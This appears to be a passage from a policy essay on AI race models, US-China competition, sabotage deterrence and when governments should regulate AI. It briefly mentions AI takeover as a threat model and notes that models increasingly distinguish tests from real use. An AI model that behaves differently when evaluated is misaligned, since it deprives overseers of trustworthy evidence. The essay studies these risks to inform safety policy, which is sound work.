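If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose the same safety level *s* and each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*, which raises its expected payoff by *sε*. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = ½, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

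If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the solution is for it to choose *s* = *x*/2, where *s* is the probability that its AI works if it wins, so weaker teams take more risks. When the rival follows this rule, a team wins with probability 2(*x* − *s*). The probability that it wins and its AI works is therefore 2*s*(*x* − *s*), which is largest at *s* = *x*/2, so neither team can gain by changing its rule.

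If both teams' capabilities are public, the weaker team can overtake the leader by setting its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap in capability. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety level until it equals that gap, so that the weaker team can't overtake it even with no safety at all.

Making the teams' capabilities public makes a race more dangerous when the teams are close and safer when one is far ahead. If their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows any capabilities, 60% when each knows only its own, and 70% when each knows both. If their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the figures are 50%, 55% and 20%.

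Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster at full enmity:

| *µ* | Two teams: no information | Two teams: own capability | Two teams: all capabilities | Five teams: no information | Five teams: own capability | Five teams: all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% | 60% | 67% | 67% |
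| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

The risk falls as ability matters more, and it is never lower when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. For two teams at *µ* = 1, reducing *e* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 50% to 0% when neither team knows any capabilities, from 67% to 56% when each knows only its own, and from 67% to 42% when each knows both. So at *e* = 0.5, it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own.

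Adding teams usually increases the danger. It reduces the danger only when each team knows just its own capability and *µ* is high enough that the race is already fairly safe. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. At full enmity, five teams become safer than two when *µ* passes about 7.3, where the risk is about 2.5% with either number of teams. At half enmity, this happens at about 3.8, where the risk is about 5%.

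In ChinAI, Ding quotes this reversal when questioning Anthropic's claim that a large American lead would make AI safer. The reversal gives Ding little support because it concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead. In the case with public information, the leader's safety rises with the size of its lead, which supports Anthropic's claim.

In this heavily simplified model, teams choose their precautions once, the highest score always wins, and a more cautious team can never learn anything useful from its caution. The model explains why careful people might cut corners, but its percentages are not estimates of the risk from real AI.

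### Luck and uncertainty about rivals

Real research involves luck, so the better team doesn't always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add this to the model. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50.

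Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves the odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. In an example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6, and safer when it is lower. If luck matters a lot, a leader gains little by cutting corners, even when it knows its rival is close.

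They also consider races with several risky tests, in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Both sides then cut safety further, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival.

Publishing each country's progress in an AI race could calm or frighten the countries involved. An estimate that China is eight months behind might reassure American officials if they think eight months is a large lead, but alarm them if they think a little extra Chinese effort could close the gap.

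### Firms that watch each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms that develop AI and can change speed as they go, while safety improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm can race or it can pace, which means developing more slowly than it could.

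The outcome depends on four numbers:

- *λ* is the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster.
- *g* is the speed at which safety improves, compared with the fastest possible development.
- *α* is how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profit.
- *β* is how quickly its rival's progress lowers its profit.

If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain pacing. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing regardless of what happens is no longer an equilibrium. Between these thresholds, both racing and pacing are self-enforcing. With *g* = ½, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

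Two sensible firms in the middle range could race because each expects the other to. A firm can also decide against slowing down even when doing so would reduce its profit only slightly. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, loses about 1.5% of its expected profit, and that small loss is enough to keep it from slowing down.

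Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms can hide new models for a while, one that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. With the same numbers (a constant *λ* of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3), pacing can survive a delay of up to 0.61 units of time under the paper's formula. If *λ* is 0.6, meaning firms are less afraid of disaster, the longest delay is only 0.09, so they need to find out what their rivals are doing much sooner.

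*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game with a similar middle range, in which mutual safety and mutual unsafe development are both stable. If both players always develop safely, each can expect 59 points. A player who is always unsafe against a safe rival can expect 121.6 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore stable only if the chance of disaster is at least 51.5%, while mutual unsafe development remains stable until that chance reaches 92.1%. The thresholds are high because the game's prize is very large. In the experiment, players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often.

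In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster, so it may as well try to win.

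Giving every competitor more resources can make AI safer when there are few of them, because firms spend some of the extra on safety, but it can make AI less safe when there are many. This complicates the case for restricting compute, though the model covers changes to every firm's resources, not taking chips from only one firm.

Polborn (2025), who later worked on the model with Bueno de Mesquita, had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In Polborn's earlier model, a second competitor creates the danger, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. One of these models alone is not a sound basis for deciding how many AI labs there should be.

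Competition might also have benefits that most race models leave out. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may delay to learn from its rivals' mistakes. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition to release new models has encouraged labs to build better tools for making AI do what people want. This is plausible for faults that annoy customers, but less reassuring about faults that appear only when an AI is powerful enough to do great harm.

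*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the risk from racing comes from competition for the prize and how much comes from each competitor ignoring part of the risk it creates for others. Its example assumes that three racing labs take 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. Competition for the prize explains roughly 65% of the difference in risk, or 44% if the risk at full speed is only 25%.

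Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if each published its discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. This is consistent with *Racing to the Precipice*, where information is dangerous because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Sharing the discoveries themselves removes the lead. Governments are unlikely to accept complete openness, since foreign rivals would get the discoveries too.

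### Why a near date makes fear more dangerous

The models don't say in which year AI will arrive, but an early date affects several of the things they depend on.

People who expect fast progress are also likely to see a race as decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the American estimates were good enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and the government spent heavily to get there first. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was improbable, but some scientists remained uneasy until the first test.

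A scaling law could have a similar effect by making it clearer how much an extra billion dollars of chips will improve a model. A government that trusts the law has more reason to think that extra effort will decide the race.

Faster AI progress also leaves less time to build trust. Rendall and colleagues point out that the superpowers took decades to develop procedures for managing the risk of nuclear war, and have no equivalent for AI more capable than people. If such AI arrives in two years, a government may have to judge its rival's intentions before inspectors have visited any data centres.

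Expecting a decisive AI system soon can discourage the side that is behind from racing, but it may do something worse instead. If China is eight months behind and expects the United States to have such a system in three months, working faster won't close the gap in time. China can negotiate, steal the model or try to destroy it. If the system is ten years away, China has time to catch up, and the American project might fail or both countries might change governments before then.

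Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that some event makes an attack unnecessary. The chance that no such event happens before AI arrives is 64% if AI is two years away and 11% if it is ten years away. The follower has much less reason to attack now when AI is ten years away, even if it fears the finished system just as much.

Research on ordinary weapons offers some support for this. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which the estimated time until a rival finishes a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of the rival's programme does. Even a wrong forecast can therefore be dangerous, because governments act on the date they believe.

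### Several dangers at once

Defeat and war, two of the dangers that Rendall and colleagues see in a race, are familiar from earlier arms races. AI makes war more likely partly because its capabilities are hard to measure. Two governments can compare missiles, but they may disagree about whose AI is better, and each may expect to win.

Loss of control is a new risk, and a race makes it more likely by crowding out safety work. Rendall and colleagues also mention the "unilateralist's curse". If many groups can build a dangerous system and each judges for itself whether it's safe, the most optimistic group decides for everyone whether to build it.

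*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that racing is dangerous. If superintelligence would defeat any army, an adversary has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. Losing control of something that powerful would threaten its creators too. If they kept control, a few people would have enough power to end democracy in the country the project was supposed to protect.

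Katzke and Futerman think of these as three barriers a country has to get past to win. If it had an 80% chance at each, it would get past all three about half the time. It would also have to finish before its rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of shocks that together collapse society, and a gradual, unintended transfer of power to AI. They say these rest on substantially different assumptions, so someone who rejects the assumptions behind one danger still has reason to worry about the others. This is only partly true, because misuse and preventive war, as they describe them, both depend on AI giving someone a decisive strategic advantage. Anyone who agrees with Fearon that nuclear weapons prevent such an advantage has less reason to worry about either.

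The same objection applies to *The Manhattan Trap*. If no AI can overcome nuclear weapons, a rival has less reason to attack. The argument for racing then disappears, and so does much of the argument against it. Mateusz replies that the two countries might discover this only after racing. They could then end up in a stand-off like the Cold War, with more dangerous weapons and no winner.

Supporters of racing also reply that restraint is useless if the other side won't restrain itself. In the first table, a country whose opponent is certain to race gets 2 points by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified in that case, but they deny that anyone can be certain an opponent will race, and they point out that a country's own behaviour affects what its opponent does.

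### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments deter a race by threatening sabotage. If one country tried to dominate AI, its rivals could disrupt the project with cyberattacks and, if these failed, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, no country would try. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

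The proposal has the advantage of not requiring trust. It might also encourage negotiation, since both countries would prefer an inspection to an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are among the strongest critics of racing, think carefully designed deterrence could be a useful alternative.

Rendall and colleagues raise two practical doubts about attacking a rival's AI project. A cyberattack might not stop a large project, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. But they might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

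A more basic problem is knowing when to attack. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but an AI project can pass a dangerous threshold when a lab finds a better algorithm, with no change visible from outside. Governments may be too late if they wait for clear evidence, but if they act on a forecast they may bomb a company that was only improving a chatbot. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a follower faces a milder version of this problem when it can't see a rival's new models.

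Sabotage also only delays the other side. A country that has lost a data centre still has its researchers and algorithms, and it now has proof that its rival is hostile, so it would probably build the next data centre underground.

### Is China racing to the same goal?

The argument for racing assumes that the rival is racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing only if its main aim in AI is to reach AGI before others, so a country can spend heavily on AI without racing.

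Most of the evidence suggests that Beijing cares more about using AI than about reaching AGI. Mateusz found in early 2025 that the Communist Party treated AI as one major priority among many and cared mainly about particular applications. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AI without citing evidence that China planned to gain a decisive advantage through AGI. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, but none for reaching AGI.

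Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly concludes that industry constraints and Beijing's policies have led Chinese developers to compete on "other axes of progress". But a shortage of chips is one of those constraints, so these developers' behaviour doesn't show what they would do if they had as much compute as American labs.

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no sign that China was openly trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, or that either country had the level of secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, who writes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the race narrative. Many of them work in the technology industry, which benefits if the government sees regulation as a gift to China. American policy also does not fit an all-out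 race, since the government has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful chips to China.

Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than their government's plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the aim was superintelligence. Their recent models, and the shift away from open weights that Anthropic reports, are also consistent with trying to catch up with the frontier.

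A company's ambition is weaker evidence of a country's intentions than a government programme is, because a company wants customers and investors and can't order an attack. Still, if a Chinese company built a very powerful system, the government could probably take control of it. The United States is in a similar position, because its companies say they are building superintelligence while its government's aims keep changing.

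Chinese companies seem to be racing to catch up, but no outsider has shown that the state is racing for dominance. Public documents can't settle whether it is, since a government with a secret programme would publish much the same plans. The lack of evidence still matters, because the proposed response, a large American project, could create the programme it is meant to defeat. It would give Chinese leaders a much better reason to start one than they seem to have had in 2025.

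### False alarms in earlier races

Writers on AI often point out that the United States has raced before against rivals it wrongly believed were ahead. During the Second World War, fear of a German atomic bomb helped to persuade Albert Einstein to support an American one. Einstein later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail. The fear was reasonable at first, because Germany had a nuclear programme, but Allied intelligence concluded in late 1944 that the Germans were far from having a weapon. The Americans continued their own programme and finished a bomb the following year.

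In the 1950s, American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead, first in bombers and then in missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1957 that factories were producing missiles "like sausages", perhaps hoping that the Americans would give up. Instead, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own.

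By 1961 the Americans knew that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four, yet by 1965 they had more than 1,000. In both this case and the German one, the project continued after people discovered the mistake that had helped to justify it. By then each project had money, staff and supporters, and the Soviet Union had a real reason to respond.

The comparison with AI holds best in two respects: rivals' capabilities are hidden, and some of the people describing them gain from exaggerating the threat. The Air Force wanted missiles and overestimated how many the enemy had. AI companies want chips, contracts and light regulation, which gives them an incentive to make a foreign threat sound close. Outsiders can't easily check what a lab has built but not released, just as they couldn't count missiles before they had good photographs.

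The comparison holds less well for the current gap between American and Chinese AI. Anyone can test a Chinese model once it is public, and American testers have found the best ones several months behind. Few people who want to race claim that China is ahead. They say it might catch up, or that it would take the lead if the United States stopped, and evidence about where China is now can't disprove either prediction.

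Missiles were dangerous mainly if somebody fired them, so building too many wasted money and made a war more destructive. An AI race, however, could cause a disaster during development. If Armstrong and colleagues are right about how competitors behave, a false alarm about AI could cause harm before anyone discovered it was false.

Governments have sometimes worried too little about rivals, as well as too much. The United States underestimated the Soviet space programme until Sputnik, the first satellite, went into orbit in October 1957. South Africa secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons in closed cities that most maps didn't show. These cases suggest that a quiet rival isn't necessarily harmless, but none of them shows that racing would have been the right response.

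## Acting early or waiting for evidence

A government that acts on a forecast may misjudge the danger, as the United States did with Soviet missiles. If it waits for proof, it may have too little time left to respond. It can choose between these risks without knowing exactly when transformative AI will arrive, as long as it has a rough idea of how likely a capability is to arrive each year, how much a delay would improve its response, and which mistakes it could correct later.

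### Too early to know, too late to control

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. A government can change the course of a new technology fairly easily, but nobody knows yet what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and resist attempts to control it.

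AI's rapid progress makes this worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. If a law takes three years to come into effect and the compute used to train the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year, that compute will grow 125-fold in the meantime.

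Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma". Early action may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting may not provide the evidence on its own, because companies keep much of what they know about their models private and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A government that wants to learn from waiting may first have to require companies to disclose more.

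Governments have often escaped Collingridge's dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well. Some new technologies did harm in familiar ways, as when a new factory process produces a pollutant that regulators already understand. With others, such as nuclear power and aviation, accidents were hard to predict, but a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems and could build in several layers of protection.

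The article finds that risks are harder to manage when their causes are newly identified, when they depend on how people respond, or when the technology is diffuse and loosely defined. All of these apply to AI, although frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that a few companies train the models in a few very large data centres. The article also warns that regulation can safely lag behind a technology only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

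### When another year is worth waiting for

Suppose a government is considering a safety rule and could write a better one with another year of evidence. It should wait only if

gain from a better rule > chance that the capability arrives that year × loss from being unprepared

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loss would be 100 and the gain from better design would be 6. If the capability has a 10% chance of arriving within the year, the expected loss from waiting is 10, which is more than the gain, so the government should act now. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 5, so it should wait. The two options are equal at 6%, or slightly less if we account for a better rule being no use when it comes after the capability.

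The loss in this comparison includes only the harm that the rule would prevent. If the rule would prevent half of the harm, the break-even chance doubles to 12%. The gain from waiting also includes the year of compliance costs that companies avoid.

Forecasters usually give the chance that something will happen by a certain date, which a government has to convert into a yearly chance. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the standard formula, in which a constant rate *h* over *t* years gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*ht*). Ege Erdil, one of the more sceptical forecasters quoted earlier, gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which is about 10% a year. If the yearly chance is constant, a median date ten years away implies a 6.7% chance each year, and a median date 20 years away implies 3.4%.

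With these invented numbers, even Erdil's forecast would justify acting now. If another year of evidence were worth 20 instead of 6, the same forecast would justify waiting. Two people who agree about the date can therefore disagree about how urgent it is to act, because one expects to learn much more over the next year than the other.

Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is not itself a reason to wait. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks it is probably a decade away. Even so, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, calls it a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

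Most rules also take time to work. Suppose the capability, if it hasn't arrived earlier, has a 2% chance of arriving in 2027, 4% in 2028, 8% in 2029 and 10% in 2030. If the break-even chance is 6%, a government could wait until the start of 2029 to adopt a rule that works immediately. If the rule takes two years to work, the government has to adopt it at the start of 2027 to protect the country in 2029. The capability would then have only a 2% chance of arriving that year, so the decision may be hard to explain to voters.

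But a long lead time doesn't always make a decision more urgent. In the earlier example of slowing compute growth, the yearly chance was 9.8% for four years and then fell to 2.5%. A rule that would need five years to take effect would miss the dangerous period even if the government began today, so there would be no hurry to start on it. A cruder measure that worked within months would be more useful.

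A government could also start now on tasks that take years and depend little on which danger appears first: hiring testers, building secure facilities and giving an agency legal powers. It could write the technical standards later, when it knows more.

### The economics of going slowly

Regulating early may delay a technology that would go ahead if governments waited, and economists have mostly studied whether that delay is worthwhile.

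*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, the danger appears at a random time, and some industries that have switched can't go back. The longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely it is that the danger exists. The best policy is therefore to start with the least risky industries and add others as confidence grows.

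In their example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology has a hidden danger, which would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the industries that switch to the new technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times what those industries produce. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, it should take about 40 years to reach every industry. If it improves by 3.8% a year, it should take almost 60.

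Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, they assume that a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Second, delay sacrifices relatively little value when most of the benefits lie far in the future. With their discount rate of 4%, postponing the faster technology by a year loses about 0.2% of its total value, compared with about 1.4% for the slower one. In the published version of 2024, they call the result paradoxical and limit it to cases where the damage would be large.

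The 40 and 60 years depend heavily on how quickly a hidden danger would appear, so they shouldn't be taken as advice about AI. If it took two years on average instead of 20, the same formula would give 12 or 13 years for either technology. In the model, people also learn equally fast whether one industry or all of them use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

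In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people can learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. Using it reveals dangers that appear only at scale, but people may then be unable to scale back. Waiting can reveal side effects without that risk, but it delays the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that a regulator limit how much a company can expand the technology in each period, and raise that limit faster or slower as evidence comes in.

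The regulator sets the limit at the pace of expansion it would choose itself, given what it knows. A company that cares less than the public about possible harm will often expand up to the limit. If it stops short, it may know something the regulator doesn't, and the public benefits from its caution. The public therefore does at least as well, on average, as if the regulator had made every decision itself, even if the regulator has no idea what the company knows.

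Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, under their assumptions, among policies with such a guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would still want to follow later. That matters because companies have little reason to prepare for a rule they expect the government to abandon. But the guarantee depends on the regulator's own judgement, and a regulator that wrongly thinks AI is safe will set the limit too high. The model also has no foreign rival that could ignore the limit.

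An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar result with a fixed tax on research up to a strict maximum. It found that other policies can fail very badly when warnings are rare and a company stays mildly optimistic until something goes wrong. This pattern is plausible for extreme risks such as pandemics, nuclear meltdowns and AI catastrophes.

### Lives lost by delay

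If AI could cure diseases and slow ageing, people would die while they waited for it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the 170,000 people who die each day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Average life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%:

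(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The answer changes if people can wait while safety improves. Each year of waiting costs about 2.5% of the people who could have benefited, so it is worthwhile only if safety work reduces the risk by enough. Bostrom's basic assumptions give these approximate results when the initial risk is 50%:

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
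| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Delays are longest when progress is moderate, because waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Gan argues that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection, and nobody has measured how well it does this.

The 97% figure depends on averaging across people. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would reject. Bostrom also counts only people alive now, though he says in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a full judgement must include other factors, such as the aim of minimising existential risk. Including future generations would make extinction far worse and a few years' delay less important by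 comparison. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström says he thinks the paper mostly favours rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent".

Bostrom's calculation still helps to show that supporters of delay have to establish that a slower pace would reduce the danger. Some people will die because of the delay if AI would have cured them. Old and seriously ill people may therefore reasonably want to go faster than young and healthy ones.

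### Bad rules and lost powers

Both early and late action can have effects that a government can't undo. If it acts early, companies spend money they can't recover on equipment and procedures, and a poor rule may survive because changing a law is difficult. If it acts late, the harm may be permanent. The economist Charles Sims notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than irreversible damage in environmental policy, which makes waiting more attractive. Sims re-examines this result for cases with a tipping point that a government could still avoid, a situation closer to what many people fear from AI.

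Option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known, can support either waiting or acting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some kind of AI is dangerous. The danger would cost 100, and a ban that prevents it would cost 20. A ban today is not worthwhile, because it costs more than the expected loss of 10. But if research will settle the question within a year, before any harm occurs, the government can wait and impose the ban only if the AI proves dangerous. The expected cost is then 10% of 20, or 2. The option value is 8, the difference between this cost and the expected loss of 10 without a ban.

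This benefit disappears if the government can no longer enforce a ban next year. A 50% chance of losing that power raises the expected loss from 2 to 6, so the government should accept a loss of up to 4 today to keep it. Someone who thinks a ban would be premature can therefore still support measures that keep one possible.

### How the power to restrain AI could disappear

In *The Closing Window*, published in August, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes how governments might lose this power. The paper considers a system that limits training compute, keeps large groups of chips in monitored data centres, and lets countries check on one another. Such a system relies on dangerous models needing many chips that governments can find.

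Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, but smuggling and legal sales are rapidly increasing the number of chips elsewhere. A government would find it much easier to put location trackers in new chips than to find old ones. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent sales, then after a year's delay 60% of it would be in chips sold that year without trackers. A year later, those chips would make up only 24% of the total, but there might still be enough of them to train a dangerous model.

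Distributed training lets a developer train one model across many sites, each of which might be small enough to escape monitoring. AI companies and smaller groups are still publishing better ways to do it.

More efficient algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. At the slower rate, 100 chips would be enough after 6.3 years, and at the faster rate, after 1.7 years. A government could restrict research into better algorithms, which is easier while only a few people can advance the state of the art. If AI systems could do that research, restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less.

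A dangerous model is harder for a government to control once someone has trained it. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers make many copies during training. No country can yet prove to another that it has deleted them all. Barnett therefore wants restrictions to apply before training, including to models that aren't dangerous themselves but could help build dangerous ones.

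Barnett distinguishes developments that governments could reverse from those they probably couldn't:

| Development | How hard it would be to reverse |
|---|---|
| Rival countries refuse inspections | Reversible |
| AI companies gain political influence | Reversible |
| Untracked chips become widespread | Difficult |
| Developers learn to train across many small sites | Difficult |
| Algorithms need much less compute | Almost impossible |
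| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. The suggested first steps, none of which would stop AI development, are to track chips, keep chip production in few places, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, follow AI capabilities and talk to China.

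The case for tracking new chips is strong, because tracking gets harder with every year of sales and would also help enforce export controls. The general argument is a weaker guide to how much to spend, because if nobody can see the point of no return, that would justify urgent action in any year. One drawback of the measures is that a tracker its owner can't switch off gives a government lasting power over private computers. Barnett also accepts that the full system is less useful to governments that would settle for less certainty, for example by making companies legally liable for harm.

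### What should set off a rule

A government can rely less on forecasts by choosing measures that help no matter when advanced AI arrives, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better security at labs. Another year of evidence would improve these measures only slightly. Suppose a reporting law would prevent a loss of 20, and waiting a year would add 0.5 to the law's value. The government should then act now if the chance of that loss during the year is above 2.5% (0.5 divided by 20).

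But these measures may not be enough. Another mistake listed in the interview with Ord is choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than to maximise impact. A government that does only what everyone would approve of in hindsight may do little about the most dangerous possibility.

Sarma and colleagues suggest timing each policy by the evidence relevant to it. Investment in innovation can continue whatever the forecast. Security measures should respond to new capabilities that change the balance between attackers and defenders, and policies for workers can respond to changes in jobs and wages. The last suggestion is in some tension with their warning that stronger unemployment insurance takes years to set up.

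Another approach is to write a rule in advance and apply it once an AI system demonstrates a certain ability. Companies already make "if-then" commitments of this kind, promising specific safeguards if a model can do certain things. Such a rule can take effect at the right time even if every forecast of AI progress was wrong.

But the trigger has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose the trigger is AI that can complete three-week software projects, roughly the point at which Sarma and colleagues would reassess plans, and the concern is AI that can do a year's work unaided. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo uses, AI would go from the first to the second in about 16 months. A legislature that started writing a law when the trigger was reached would probably be too late, while one that had already passed the law would only need to bring it into force.

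Tests can also miss a dangerous ability. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe passes a test 90% of the time, one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time, and one with a 50% chance passes half the time. A few passes make it unlikely that a system has the 50% risk, but they hardly distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% risk. Even so, Bostrom finds that basing the launch decision on test results does better than fixing a launch date, provided that the people in charge will delay when a system fails.

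The automation of AI research may be the most useful trigger for action, since Sarma and colleagues consider it the best early sign of rapid progress. But outsiders may not be able to see it, because individual labs may not want to publish figures that could help competitors or attract regulators. Sarma and colleagues also think annual reviews would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s.

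A rule based on planned training compute gives earlier warning, because a developer knows before training begins roughly how much compute a model will use. Inspectors can also count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence. But the amount of compute that makes a model dangerous keeps changing. Bengio and colleagues point out that a limit on training compute also doesn't account for the gains from letting a model use more compute when it answers.

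Compute thresholds and capability tests work better together. Compute can determine which models a developer has to submit for testing, and the results can determine what happens next. A threshold that is too low wastes testers' time on harmless models, but that is better than missing a dangerous one because the threshold was too high. This is a good reason to set it low and lower it further as algorithms improve.

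### Why Dario Amodei stopped waiting

Amodei has argued for both waiting and acting. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might eventually act dangerously by itself or help people make biological weapons, but didn't know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed at catastrophic risks, because he feared that an early law would impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers.

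He had seen how this could happen with Anthropic's own safety policy. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the work could easily go into ones that hardly matter, while the list leaves out some of the biggest risks. A law is also much harder to change than a company's own policy. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. It hoped this information would help legislators write better rules later.

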